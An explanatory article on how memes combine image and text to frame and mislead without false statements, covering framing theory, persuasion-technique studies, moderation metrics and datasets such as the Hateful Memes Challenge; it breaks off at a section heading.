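# Memes, disinformation and manipulation: why images and irony make harmful framing hard to detect

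## What memes, framing and automated moderation are

An internet meme is an image, usually with short text on it, that people copy, alter and share. Most memes are jokes about everyday life. Some carry political messages, and some of those spread hostility or false beliefs about a person or group. Social media companies use software to look for harmful posts, but memes are particularly hard for it to assess because their point often can't be understood from the picture or the words alone.

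The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976, in *The Selfish Gene*, for any small unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation, such as a tune or a catchphrase. The communication scholar Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, kept the idea of imitation but dropped most of the biology. She defines an internet meme as a group of items that share some characteristics and whose makers knew of one another's versions. People who copy a meme can keep or change its content (the ideas), its form (what we see and hear) and its stance (the maker's attitude towards the message, such as earnest or mocking). Miltner, in the handbook chapter *Internet Memes*, counts something as a meme only if people alter it as they spread it. Susan Boyle's 2009 audition on *Britain's Got Talent* spread around the world unaltered, so it was viral but not a meme, while the "Gangnam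 Style" video became a meme because it set off a wave of imitations. Research on automated detection usually narrows the word to a single image with text, as Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin (2025) do in *'Toxic' memes*, a survey of 158 studies.

### Common forms

The simplest form of meme is the captioned image, or image macro. Users of the message boards 4chan and Something Awful were already making these in the early 2000s, and in 2007 a picture of a grey cat with the words "I Can Has Cheezburger?" brought them to a mass audience. The caption need not describe the picture. *Uncovering the linguistic rules at play in internet memes* (Vandelanotte and Dancygier, 2025) discusses a meme that places the line "When you're on your lunch break and consider not going back" above Degas's painting of an absinthe drinker. The painting has nothing to do with lunch breaks, but it stands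 in for the caption's missing main clause by showing how you feel in that situation.

A picture that many people reuse in this way becomes a template, an image or layout whose conventional meaning carries over to each new caption. One shows Boromir from *The Lord of the Rings* with the opening "One does not simply…", which people complete with something close to impossible. Another, Distracted Boyfriend, is a stock photograph of a man turning to admire a woman in red while his girlfriend looks on in disbelief, and people write labels over the three figures. In *A semiotic analysis of the canonical image macro meme*, Paek (2025) interprets its fixed meaning as abandoning a lasting good for a quick thrill. She made several versions and argues that when labels hide the faces, people who know the template still get the joke and newcomers may not. Paek tested no readers, but it is hard to dispute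 that part of the meaning comes from the viewer's memory of earlier versions.

Distracted Boyfriend is also a labelling meme. *Labelling Memes* (Dancygier and Vandelanotte, 2025) explains that the labels in these memes together introduce a different subject rather than describe anything in the scene. For example, after Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the 2022 Oscars, someone put "Monday" over Smith and "me trying to enjoy the weekend" over Rock.

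Stock-character memes use a picture of a person who stands for a type of behaviour. "Scumbag Steve", for example, is the inconsiderate young man, and one of his captions reads "Uses shopping cart / Leaves it in empty parking space". The caption has no grammatical subject because the picture supplies it, so a program that reads only the words misses who the caption is about.

### Disinformation, misinformation, propaganda and manipulation

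Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. The European Commission's *Online disinformation* makes nearly the same distinction, though it also counts content that people spread for economic or political gain as disinformation. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation* gives another EU definition, which requires the content to be verifiably false or misleading and excludes reporting errors, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan commentary.

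Disinformation and misinformation differ in the sharer's intent, so the same file can be both. Its maker may post it to deceive, and someone else may forward it in good faith. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), acknowledges that in many cases it is hard, if not impossible, to tell intentional from inadvertent deception.

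During the 2020 US election campaign, Donald Trump shared a doctored video in which Joe Biden appeared to play N.W.A.'s "Fuck tha Police" from his phone at a rally. Biden had actually played a popular song by one of the event's guests. Trump's communications director defended the clip by saying, "What it is is an internet meme." The Social Science Research Council's *The new viral battlefield* argues that a change of context, in this case a president sharing it, can turn a meme like this into disinformation even if its content stays the same. That does not quite follow if disinformation is defined by intent to deceive. Deception becomes more likely when the audience is bigger and a smaller share of it is in on the joke, but this doesn't establish whether the person sharing the meme meant to deceive.

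Propaganda is defined by its purpose and organisation, and it can be truthful. *Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) describes it as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do in order to further the propagandist's aims. The book's example is John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway*, which had a known source and used real battle footage, but which Ford made to vilify the enemy and encourage patriotism. Michael Bloomberg's 2020 campaign for the Democratic nomination arguably fits too, since he paid popular Instagram accounts to post memes supporting him. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) treats disinformation as false and intended to harm, whereas propaganda may be true or false and its aims may be harmful, harmless or even good. Researchers can label propaganda techniques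 with some consistency, and *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) defines 22 of them, including smears, loaded language and the use of images to stir strong emotions.

Manipulation is the broadest of the four terms and the least settled. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) records no agreement on what the cases in between have in common. Some accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery or pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum equate manipulation with hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Guilt trips and nagging are hard to fit into that definition, because people notice them and still call them manipulative. One tactic on the encyclopedia's list, which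 requires no lie, is to fix a person's attention on something she fears and then heighten the fear.

### Framing

Framing, in the standard account given in Entman's *Framing* (1993), means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text, which is to say more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames have four functions. They define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame, through which US foreign news presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and the frame in a given text need not include all four.

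Entman's clearest evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22 percent preferred it, although both descriptions are accurate and refer to the same outcome.

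But a frame does not work on everyone. Entman notes that someone with strong civil-liberties convictions might reject compulsory AIDS testing even if a survey question mentioned only public health. He says frames are found in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture. A meme has so little text that most of the frame must come from the receiver and the culture.

### An example: the lifeboat

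Take an invented meme, a drawing of an overloaded lifeboat. Its surface content, meaning what the post literally shows and says, amounts to this:

- a lifeboat with more people in it than it can safely hold
- the name of a town on the hull
- the caption "Plenty of room!"

The implied meaning is what the intended audience should understand from a post beyond its surface content. Suppose the drawing appears in a local discussion group the week after the council agrees to house some refugees. Most members will take it to mean that newcomers will sink the town. They will also infer that anyone who says there is room is a fool, because the caption plainly contradicts the picture.

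Yet the post names no group and uses no slur. It also contains nothing a fact-checker could check, because it only compares the town to a boat that could capsize if too many people boarded. Read literally, the caption is even an invitation to come aboard.

A resident who finds the whole fear absurd could post the identical file, to make fun of neighbours who talk about a few new families as if the ship were going down. Entman's four functions come out differently for the two posters:

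| Function | A poster who fears newcomers | A poster who mocks that fear |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The town is already full | The neighbours are panicking |
| Cause | New arrivals, and the officials who admit them | Alarmist talk about a few families |
| Judgement | People who say there is room are reckless | The fear is ridiculous |
| Remedy | Let nobody else in | Calm down and make room |

Such reversals do happen. In 2007 a young blogger, Chris Crocker, posted a tearful video begging the public to leave the singer Britney Spears alone. Shifman examined 20 of its most-viewed imitations. Virtually all kept the form, one person in front of a white cloth, but only two repeated Crocker's words. The great majority replaced his earnestness with irony, which is saying something one does not mean so that the audience notices the gap. Her sample was small and she chose it for popularity, so it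 cannot show how common reversal is, but it does show that a faithful copy of the form can carry the opposite message. Crocker's imitators gave viewers some clues, such as wigs and exaggerated shouting, whereas the two lifeboat posts use the same file, so nothing in the image distinguishes them.

### Automated moderation and its measures

Automated moderation is the use of software to find posts that may break a platform's rules, and to remove them, show them to fewer people or pass them to a human reviewer. One reason for it is the volume of posts. Another is that human moderators, many of them in the Philippines, India and Kenya, risk their mental health through long exposure to such material, according to Martinez Pandiani and colleagues.

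A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Developers train it on examples labelled, for instance, "harmful" or "harmless". It then gives each new meme a score, and the system flags any meme that scores above a chosen threshold. A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be what its developers intended. Da San Martino and colleagues describe a model that sorted news articles into trusted, satire, hoax and propaganda. It did well only on articles from outlets it had trained on, so it may have learned to recognise the outlets.

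A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. A moderator can give it the lifeboat post and a written rule, then ask whether the post breaks the rule and why. If the answer can be reduced to yes or no, researchers can score it as they score a classifier.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 of 1,000 memes harmful. A classifier flags 80 memes, including 60 of those 100.

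- Precision is the share of flagged memes that are harmful: 60 / 80 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of harmful memes that the classifier flags: 60 / 100 = 0.60.

So the classifier wrongly flags 20 harmless memes and misses 40 harmful ones. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and costs precision.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 in this example. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values. A program that flagged all 1,000 memes would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18.

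Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, however rare. For the harmless memes F1 is 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.82. Accuracy, the share of all memes that the program gets right, is higher, at 94 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90 percent accuracy on the same set with a macro-F1 of 0.47.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless memes wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful memes are. If only 10 of the 1,000 memes were harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 6 and wrongly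 flag 22. Its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.21, but its AUROC would not change. A good AUROC on a test set with many harmful memes is therefore a poor guide to how many harmless posts a platform would flag.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the first set of figures came from two people, one calling 100 of the 1,000 memes harmful and the other 80, with 60 in common, they would agree on 940 memes, or 0.94 of the total. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.836 of the total. Kappa would then be 0.104 / 0.164, or about 0.63.

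Researchers mostly use kappa to check the human labels that classifiers learn from. If raters disagree about memes like the lifeboat, with some seeing hostility and others mockery, kappa falls. Some of what later counts as classifier error is then disagreement among the raters.

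## How a meme can mislead without stating anything false

Fact-checkers pick out a statement, compare it with the evidence and publish a verdict. This works when a meme contains a false statement, such as the claim in some 2016 memes that Americans could vote by text message, but the lifeboat drawing contains no such statement.

A determined fact-checker could write out the implied meaning and check that instead. For the poster who fears newcomers, two of Entman's four functions, the judgement (people who say there is room are reckless) and the remedy (let nobody else in), are opinions that no evidence could settle. The cause is factual, but everyone already knows that the council agreed to house some refugees. The only claim left to check is the problem, that the town is full. Suppose the town has 300 empty homes and the council has agreed to house 12 families. Somebody should certainly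 post those figures under the drawing. But the poster never mentioned housing, and he can reply that he was thinking of school places, or that it was only a joke.

The comparison with a boat also brings in assumptions he never had to defend. A lifeboat has a fixed capacity and each extra passenger endangers the rest, but a town can build houses, and its new residents may work and pay taxes. When a neighbour posts the same file to mock the fear, his post is no easier to check. Some people may have asked a sensible question about school places, and he lumps them in with those who are panicking.

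### Misleading with true statements

A meme can mislead by leaving something out, even when everything it states is true. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a meme offering a "science lesson" to people at a global warming conference. It shows an iceberg melting into the ocean, to suggest that melting ice doesn't raise sea level. This is roughly correct for floating ice, because an iceberg already displaces its own weight of water. But the meme leaves out ice on land, which does raise sea level when it melts. Users of X pointed this out in a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate and the platform can display under a post.

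A label applied to many accurate stories can have a similar effect. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) describes the practice of reporting crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by other people as "Black crime" or "immigrant crime". The right-wing site Breitbart had a "Black Crime" tag but no equivalent for white offenders. A fact-checker could confirm every story under such a tag without correcting the impression the tag creates.

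Borenstein and colleagues collected 26,979 image posts in seven languages from X, all with a Community Note, and used a vision-language model to sort them by how the image misled. The largest category, with more than 7,000 posts, was "slanted", which mainly covers real pictures that give a biased impression of the text's subject. When they applied the same categories to images that professional fact-checkers had examined, the most common was "mismatch", in which a real picture is linked to the wrong event, place or person.

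Part of the difference between the two collections may be that fact-checkers pick cases with a definite answer and leave the slanted ones alone. But the fact-checkers' collection is also older, and "slanted" is a broad category that includes exaggeration and pseudoscience. It covers maps that claim to predict earthquakes, for example, which do state something false. Both collections also consist of posts that somebody found a way to correct, so a meme like the lifeboat, which gives people little to correct, is probably rarer in both than it is online.

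### Persuasion techniques

When a meme states nothing false, researchers can still study how it persuades. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) ran a competition, *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, in which research teams built programs to find 22 persuasion techniques in memes. The organisers collected 950 memes in 2020 from 26 public Facebook groups. Most of the groups discussed US and Canadian politics, from left, right and centre, and the rest covered subjects such as vaccines and gender equality. Annotators first labelled the techniques in each meme's text alone, then those in the text and image together. The table shows some of the techniques and the number of memes in which annotators found each one.

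| Technique | What it consists of | Text alone | Whole meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with a strong emotional charge | 489 | 492 |
| Name calling or labelling | Giving the target a label that the audience hates or admires | 300 | 347 |
| Smears | Damaging the reputation of a person or group | 263 | 602 |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | 84 | 111 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Winning support by making people anxious about the alternative | 57 | 91 |
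| Glittering generalities | Words or symbols of things the audience values, such as peace | 44 | 112 |
| Transfer | Projecting the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another | not applicable | 95 |
| Appeal to strong emotions | Pictures with a strong emotional charge | not applicable | 90 |

Loaded language hardly changes between the two columns because it depends on word choice, but smears more than double. In one meme about the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar, annotators who saw only the text found only techniques such as loaded language and name calling. They added the smear label once they could see from the picture that the words were a dialogue and that she was the target.

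None of the definitions in the table requires a false statement. The organisers' example of transfer is a hammer and sickle over the faces of two politicians, one of whom the text calls "Moscow Mitch". Another meme attacks opposition to trade unions by pointing out that Donald Trump opposes them too, but his opposition is irrelevant to whether unions are good.

But using a technique does not prove manipulation either. The guidelines' example of a slogan is "Vaccines. It isn't always about you", which many people would call a fair reminder. A program that found every technique perfectly would still flag honest campaigners along with dishonest ones. The scheme would label one lifeboat poster as appeal to fear and transfer, and the other perhaps as exaggeration and a smear against the neighbours. The drawing would not have entered the collection, though, because the organisers accepted only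 photograph-style images with a short text and excluded cartoons.

The three annotators' agreement with the final labels averaged 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several labels per item. One annotator reached only 0.56. The whole team had settled the final labels in discussion, so people who labelled the memes separately and never met would probably agree less.

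The organisers ranked the teams by micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all techniques before calculating F1, so that common techniques count for most. The best scores were:

- 0.593 for finding techniques in the text
- 0.482 for finding them and also marking the words that carry them
- 0.581 for finding techniques in the whole meme

A program that gave every meme the single label "smears" scored 0.354 on the whole-meme task. The winning system's macro-F1, which gives rare techniques equal weight, was 0.273, so the system did badly on many of the rarer ones. A later competition, SemEval-2024 Task 4, arranged the techniques in a hierarchy, gave partial credit for near misses and added memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic. Because the scoring changed, its results can't be compared directly with those from 2021.

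Vision-language models have improved greatly since then. *When Memes Manipulate* (Dimitrov, 2026) describes a shift from narrow systems, each built for one data set, to single models that handle several languages and tasks. Borenstein and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.5 27B, for the related task of sorting posts. It is small enough to run on one graphics card. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels mixed with random decoys, and judged 79.3 percent of the model's own labels correct. The task is hard for people too. When two experts sorted 100 posts separately, they chose the same broad category for only 65.2 percent of them.

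The model's errors matter more here than its average accuracy because they were common in one of the categories closest to framing. When it classified a post as misrepresenting the relevance of its picture, it was right less than 60 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent when it traced a misleading post to a satirical source. The model also had access to the Community Note explaining what was wrong with the post, which a moderation system would not have for a new meme.

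### Labelling what a meme only implies

In *DisinfoMeme*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to label disinformation in memes, including disinformation that a meme only implies. They used keywords about the COVID-19 pandemic, Black Lives Matter and veganism to collect images from Reddit communities across the political spectrum where people often post memes. Of the 2,893 images, 1,170 were memes on one of these subjects, and 280 of those were labelled as disinformation.

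One disinformation meme in the collection suggests, without stating it, that drug companies invent diseases to make money. Viewers infer this from the picture and the word "stonks", internet slang for a big profit. Another meme is a conversation about vaccination. One character says that you can still get COVID after the vaccine, which is true, and the other replies that in that case there is no point in having it. The reasoning fails because a vaccine can lower a risk without removing it.

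Because viewers often infer a meme's false content, Qu and colleagues expected people to disagree about it and designed their labels to allow for this. Three paid workers scored each meme 3 if they thought it was actively spreading inaccurate information, 2 if it was hard to tell and 1 if they thought it was not. A meme counted as disinformation if its average score was above 2, so it was enough for one worker to choose 3 and the other two to choose 2. The researchers set this low bar because they cared more about missing cases than about false alarms. The labels therefore record what the workers thought of each meme, and nobody asked the memes' makers what they intended.

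The programs they tested did poorly. On the pandemic memes, a model given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.620. The best model given both text and picture reached only 0.632, and models given only the picture did worse than either. The text model's F1 was 0.378, while calling every meme disinformation would have scored 0.358. These models are small by today's standards and were trained on a few hundred memes, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The researchers' review of 50 of the memes is still relevant. They judged that 35 required outside knowledge, such as a news event or a television character, and that 37 required the reader to combine text and picture.

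### Pictures that viewers know are fake

*Postdigital Propaganda*, a 2026 dissertation about political content on TikTok, discusses AI-generated images of babies flying on eagles. Hardly anyone will mistake these for photographs, so a "made with AI" label gives viewers little new information. The dissertation does not count such images as disinformation in the strict sense, but treats them as politically important because they stir up feelings and recommendation systems favour posts that do so.

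A common word for this material is "slopaganda", which Klincewicz and colleagues coined for slop (unwanted AI-generated content) that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. In practice they apply it more narrowly. In 2024 Donald Trump posted AI pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, and Elon Musk posted a clip with a fake Kamala Harris voice. Klincewicz and colleagues count neither as slopaganda, because these were single posts that relied on a famous person's audience. They worry more about AI producing endless variations that suit the fears of each small group.

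A picture could plausibly influence even people who know it is fake, given two findings from psychology that Klincewicz and colleagues cite. Repeating a statement makes people more inclined to believe it, whether or not it is true. False information also continues to affect people's reasoning after they learn it is false. If you read that a politician took bribes and later find out that he refused them, some of the first impression tends to stay with you.

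Neither finding quite fits the baby on the eagle. Viewers never believed this obvious fantasy, so they have nothing to unlearn, unlike readers who believed the bribery story. The research on repetition concerns statements, and the picture contains none. Viewers might still keep an association, such as between a leader and strength or between migrants and danger. That would be enough for a frame to work, but Klincewicz and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they ask for more research on how repetition combines with other influences. For now, it is a reasonable guess that people absorb the frame of an openly fake picture.

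*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied creators of political content in India, along with people in India and Taiwan who work against propaganda. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, not to deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious because this lowered their legal and reputational risks, so a rule requiring labels on AI images would hardly affect them.

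Many others have no political aim. *Slopagande* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes an investigation by the organisation Reset Tech, which found that the great majority of operators were trying to earn money from clicks, and that divisive politics brings in traffic. If slopaganda requires a political purpose, most of their output doesn't qualify, though viewers see the same images whatever the motive.

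### Experiments on audiences

Some of the most relevant experiments used stand-up comedy and written jokes, not memes. The communication researcher Robin Nabi and her co-authors published two of them in 2007. In one, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the material funnier tended to like him more, read more closely and think of fewer objections. They were also more likely to discount the message as a joke with no bearing on their opinions.

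In the other experiment, 204 undergraduates read a message based on Chris Rock's material about the role of the market in medical research. The researchers made some versions funnier than others and put Rock's name on only some of them. Students discounted the funny versions more, and immediately afterwards these were no more persuasive than the serious ones. A week later, the funny versions had become more persuasive. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people forget why they discounted a message, here because it was only a joke, but remember the message. Recall was also better for the funny versions, at about 62 percent against 39 percent.

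This fits the worry about memes well, but it is one result from about 200 students who read one text. Someone who sees a meme for two seconds, among hundreds of others, may remember nothing of it after a week. It is also hard to compare a joke with a serious version of the same argument. In one monologue, Maher argues that gun policy should follow the guns that existed in the founders' time, so Americans would have a right to carry muskets. Nabi and her co-authors found it very difficult to write a serious version of that argument because it sounds silly in earnest. Anyone who tests the lifeboat against a plain-text version will have the same trouble.

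A joke might also change how prejudiced people behave without making anyone more prejudiced. Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson's *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004) proposes that a joke at a group's expense implies a norm that people present may take discrimination against that group lightly. On this theory, prejudiced people, who mostly hide their views for fear of criticism, take the joke as a sign that they can be less guarded.

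The 2004 article only sets out the theory, but Ford and colleagues later tested it. He reports in The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?* that men with more hostile sexism, meaning antagonism towards women, were more tolerant of gender harassment after hearing or reading sexist jokes. Newswise's *Sexist humor no laughing matter researcher says* describes two experiments. In one, men read sexist jokes, sexist statements that were not jokes, or neutral jokes, and then said how much they would give to a women's organisation. The more sexist men offered less after the sexist jokes, but not after the plain statements. In the other, men watched comedy clips and then decided how to divide funding cuts among student organisations. The more sexist men made larger cuts to the women's organisation after watching sexist clips.

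The null result for plain statements is evidence that humour matters, since the sexist content was comparable. In later experiments, jokes about Muslims increased discrimination against Muslims, but jokes about racists did not increase discrimination against racists, probably because people already feel free to express hostility to racists and a joke has no restraint to remove. The effect therefore depends on both the viewer and the target. A study that averaged over everyone who saw a meme might find almost no effect, even if a few viewers behaved noticeably worse. All these experiments measured the effect soon after the jokes, so they don't show whether it lasts.

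Research on political memes often stops at describing them. In *Digital Defiance. Memetic Warfare and Civic Resistance*, Munk (2025) followed the North Atlantic Fella Organization (NAFO), a pro-Ukrainian volunteer movement whose members post under cartoon Shiba Inu avatars. They mock Russian propaganda, Donald Trump and the Republican Party. Munk calls these memes defensive because they are meant to counter falsehoods, and memes that spread falsehoods offensive, although both kinds rely on humour and sarcasm. Munk interprets the memes and their context but doesn't measure whether they changed viewers' minds, so the ridicule may have won over undecided people or only cheered up NAFO's supporters. Munk notes that there are few detailed analyses of the impact of such campaigns.

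Even a small effect could matter if enough people see a meme. Klincewicz and colleagues argue this about close elections, though they also think the panic over Cambridge Analytica's targeted advertising in 2016 was unjustified. If ten million people saw a meme and it shifted one in a thousand of them, that would be 10,000 people, but memes from the other side, and viewers whom the meme annoyed, would cancel out some of those shifts.

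A campaign can also succeed without persuading anyone, by changing what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University studied 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. In the week after each story appeared, it made up on average about 8 percent of the conversation about him on X. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, says in the interview by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the campaign aims to change the conversation and not necessarily anyone's beliefs. These stories were false, but the lifeboat poster can have the same effect without stating anything false, since a town that spends a week arguing over whether the boat is full has accepted the poster's choice of subject.

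### Irony poisoning

"Irony poisoning" is the idea that people who keep repeating extreme views as a joke can end up holding them. Members of online forums used the term about themselves, and it reached a wider public in 2018 through press coverage of a German man who tried to set fire to a house where refugees lived. He had been exchanging racist memes and Nazi greetings online. In 2022 the Canadian Anti-Hate Network accused the far-right group Diagolon of using jokes and memes in this way to desensitize people to hateful language.

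The German case fits the idea, but other explanations fit just as well. The man may already have held these views and found in the jokes a safe way to express them, as Ford and Ferguson's theory would predict. Or he may have sought out people who made such jokes because he already sympathised with them. We also hear about him because of the fire. People who shared the same memes for a year and then lost interest don't make the news, so we can't use cases like his to estimate how often jokes lead to conviction.

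The experiments on humour cover only parts of irony poisoning. Nabi and her co-authors found that a message people had dismissed as a joke could gain influence within a week, but their participants were students who read the message only once. Irony poisoning is supposed to happen over months or years to people who make the jokes themselves. Ford's results concern people who were already prejudiced. To measure irony poisoning, researchers would have to record people's beliefs before they join a joking group, follow them long enough to see a change, and compare them with similar people who did not join. They would also need to find out what members sincerely believe, which is difficult when members habitually answer serious questions with jokes.

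## How image and text together say what neither says alone

As Qu and colleagues found, a reader often has to combine a meme's picture with its text to get the point. People usually do this too quickly to notice that they are reasoning. Two theories from before the internet, one about conversation and one about captions, help make that reasoning explicit.

### What speakers imply and what captions do

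The philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without stating it. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagines a professor writing a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. Both remarks may be true, but the reader assumes the professor knows how good the student is at philosophy and knows the reader wants to hear about it. The reader therefore concludes that the professor probably left it out because he had nothing good to say.

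This reasoning relies on what Grice called the cooperative principle, the assumption that people try to make their remarks fit the purpose of the conversation. He divided it into four maxims. Roughly, speakers should give enough information, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. When someone openly breaks a maxim, we usually look for a further meaning that would make the remark sensible.

A speaker can also take back an implicature. The professor could add "I don't mean to suggest that he is weak at philosophy", which would be odd but would not contradict the letter. He could not do this if he had written outright that the student was weak at philosophy. Implicature therefore gives an author deniability, the ability to disown an implied meaning by pointing to the surface content or saying it was a joke.

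Grice was writing about conversation, and people who see a meme often don't know who made it. But they still tend to assume that somebody put this caption on this picture for a reason, and that assumption is enough to start the same kind of reasoning.

In *Rhetoric of the Image* (1964), the French critic Roland Barthes argued that a picture has many possible meanings and that a caption can fix one of them, which he called anchorage. One of his examples is an advertisement for preserves that shows a few pieces of fruit scattered around a ladder. The picture could suggest a poor harvest, but the caption, "as if from your own garden", leads the reader to think of home-grown fruit. Barthes used the term relay for words that add something the picture does not contain, as dialogue does in a comic strip.

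The lifeboat drawing uses both anchorage and relay. The name on the hull is anchorage, because it shows that the boat stands for a particular town. "Plenty of room!" is closer to relay, because it adds the opinion of an imaginary speaker.

In many memes the picture also determines what the words mean. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) discusses a meme in which the word "blast" appears with a man in traditional dress. The picture leads readers to take "blast" as an explosion, which produces a racist stereotype. With a picture of friends dancing at a concert, the same word means a good time.

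### How two harmless parts make an insult

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give a simple example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. A reader might get from these to the insult as follows:

1. The sentence alone is a compliment to whoever "you" is.
2. The picture alone shows an animal.
3. The reader assumes that the two belong together, so the skunk must have something to do with how "you" smell.
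4. Everybody knows that skunks stink, so the meme compares the person's smell to a stink.
5. Nobody loves that smell, so the compliment can't be sincere, and the meme means "you stink".

Step 3 relies on Grice's maxim of relevance. *M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) calls the comparison in step 4 an analogical mapping, which has the form "X is Y". A meme can make such a comparison by placing words next to a picture, without the word "is" or "like". Step 5 is sarcasm, which is only one way picture and text can conflict.

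If you replace the skunk with roses, the reader makes the same connection between image and text but thinks of a pleasant smell, so the text remains a compliment. If you keep the skunk and change the text to "skunks have a very particular smell", there is no longer a "you" to insult. Kiela and colleagues call such versions benign confounders, meaning harmless near-copies of a harmful meme in which only the image or only the text has changed.

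Benign confounders reveal when a program relies on only the text or only the picture of a meme. The skunk version and the rose version contain the same sentence, so a program that reads only the text gives both the same answer and gets one wrong. A program that examines only the picture likewise gets one of the two skunk versions wrong.

A program that scores each part separately and adds the scores could get these three versions right. It would give the skunk and the compliment fairly high scores and flag a meme only if it contained both. But suppose we add another sentence, "You smell nothing like this":

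| | Skunk | Roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | insult | compliment |
| "You smell nothing like this" | reassurance | insult |

The skunk and roses pictures have scores *s* and *r*, the two sentences have scores *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*. To flag both insults, the program needs *s* + *a* > *t* and *r* + *b* > *t*, so the four scores must add up to more than 2*t*. To leave the two friendly versions alone, it needs *r* + *a* ≤ *t* and *s* + *b* ≤ *t*, so the same four scores must add up to no more than 2*t*. These requirements contradict each other, so adding or averaging the scores will fail on at least one of the four memes, however well the program scores each part. To get all four right, the program must take into account which picture appears with which sentence.

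### The Hateful Memes Challenge

In May 2020, Facebook's AI research division released 10,000 memes to test whether programs could understand image and text together. Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed memes containing slurs, because a program can catch those from the text alone. Annotators then replaced the image in each remaining meme with a licensed stock photograph that preserved the meme's meaning, and discarded the meme if they could find none. This probably excluded many memes that depend on a famous film still.

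Other annotators judged whether each new meme was hateful, meaning that it attacked people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on terrorist groups did not count, nor did attacks on famous people for reasons other than these characteristics. For each hateful meme, the annotators tried to make benign confounders by changing as little as possible. The work took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

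Half of the memes in the test set were hateful, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Kiela and colleagues reported these results, among others:

| What made the judgement | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Program using the picture only | 52.7 | 0.537 |
| Program using the text only | 62.8 | 0.690 |
| Average of separate picture and text scores | 63.2 | 0.693 |
| Best program that processed both together | 69.5 | 0.754 |
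| Trained human annotators | 84.7 | not reported |

Averaging the two scores was hardly better than ignoring the picture, as the skunk example would suggest. The programs that processed picture and text together from an early stage did better, but the best was still 15 percentage points behind people. The annotators did not always agree with each other, and their ratings had a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.684.

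The confounders do not rule out every shortcut. They make up 40 percent of the test set, half with a new picture and half with a new text. A program that ignored pictures but recognised every sentence that also appears in a hateful meme would go wrong only on the confounders with a new picture, so it would reach about 80 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) points out that annotators turned most of the hateful memes into harmless ones just by writing a caption that described the picture. A plain description is therefore a sign that the meme is harmless, which might help such a program.

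More than 3,300 people entered the competition that went with the data. According to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), the best entry, by Ron Zhu, reached an AUROC of 0.845 on a new set of memes. The top five entries used methods including combinations of several image-and-text models, hand-written rules and labels from object-detection software. AUROC is usually higher than accuracy on this task, as the table shows, so the winner's score of 0.845 still falls short of the human accuracy of 84.7 percent.

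### MuPHI: harm that comes only from the combination
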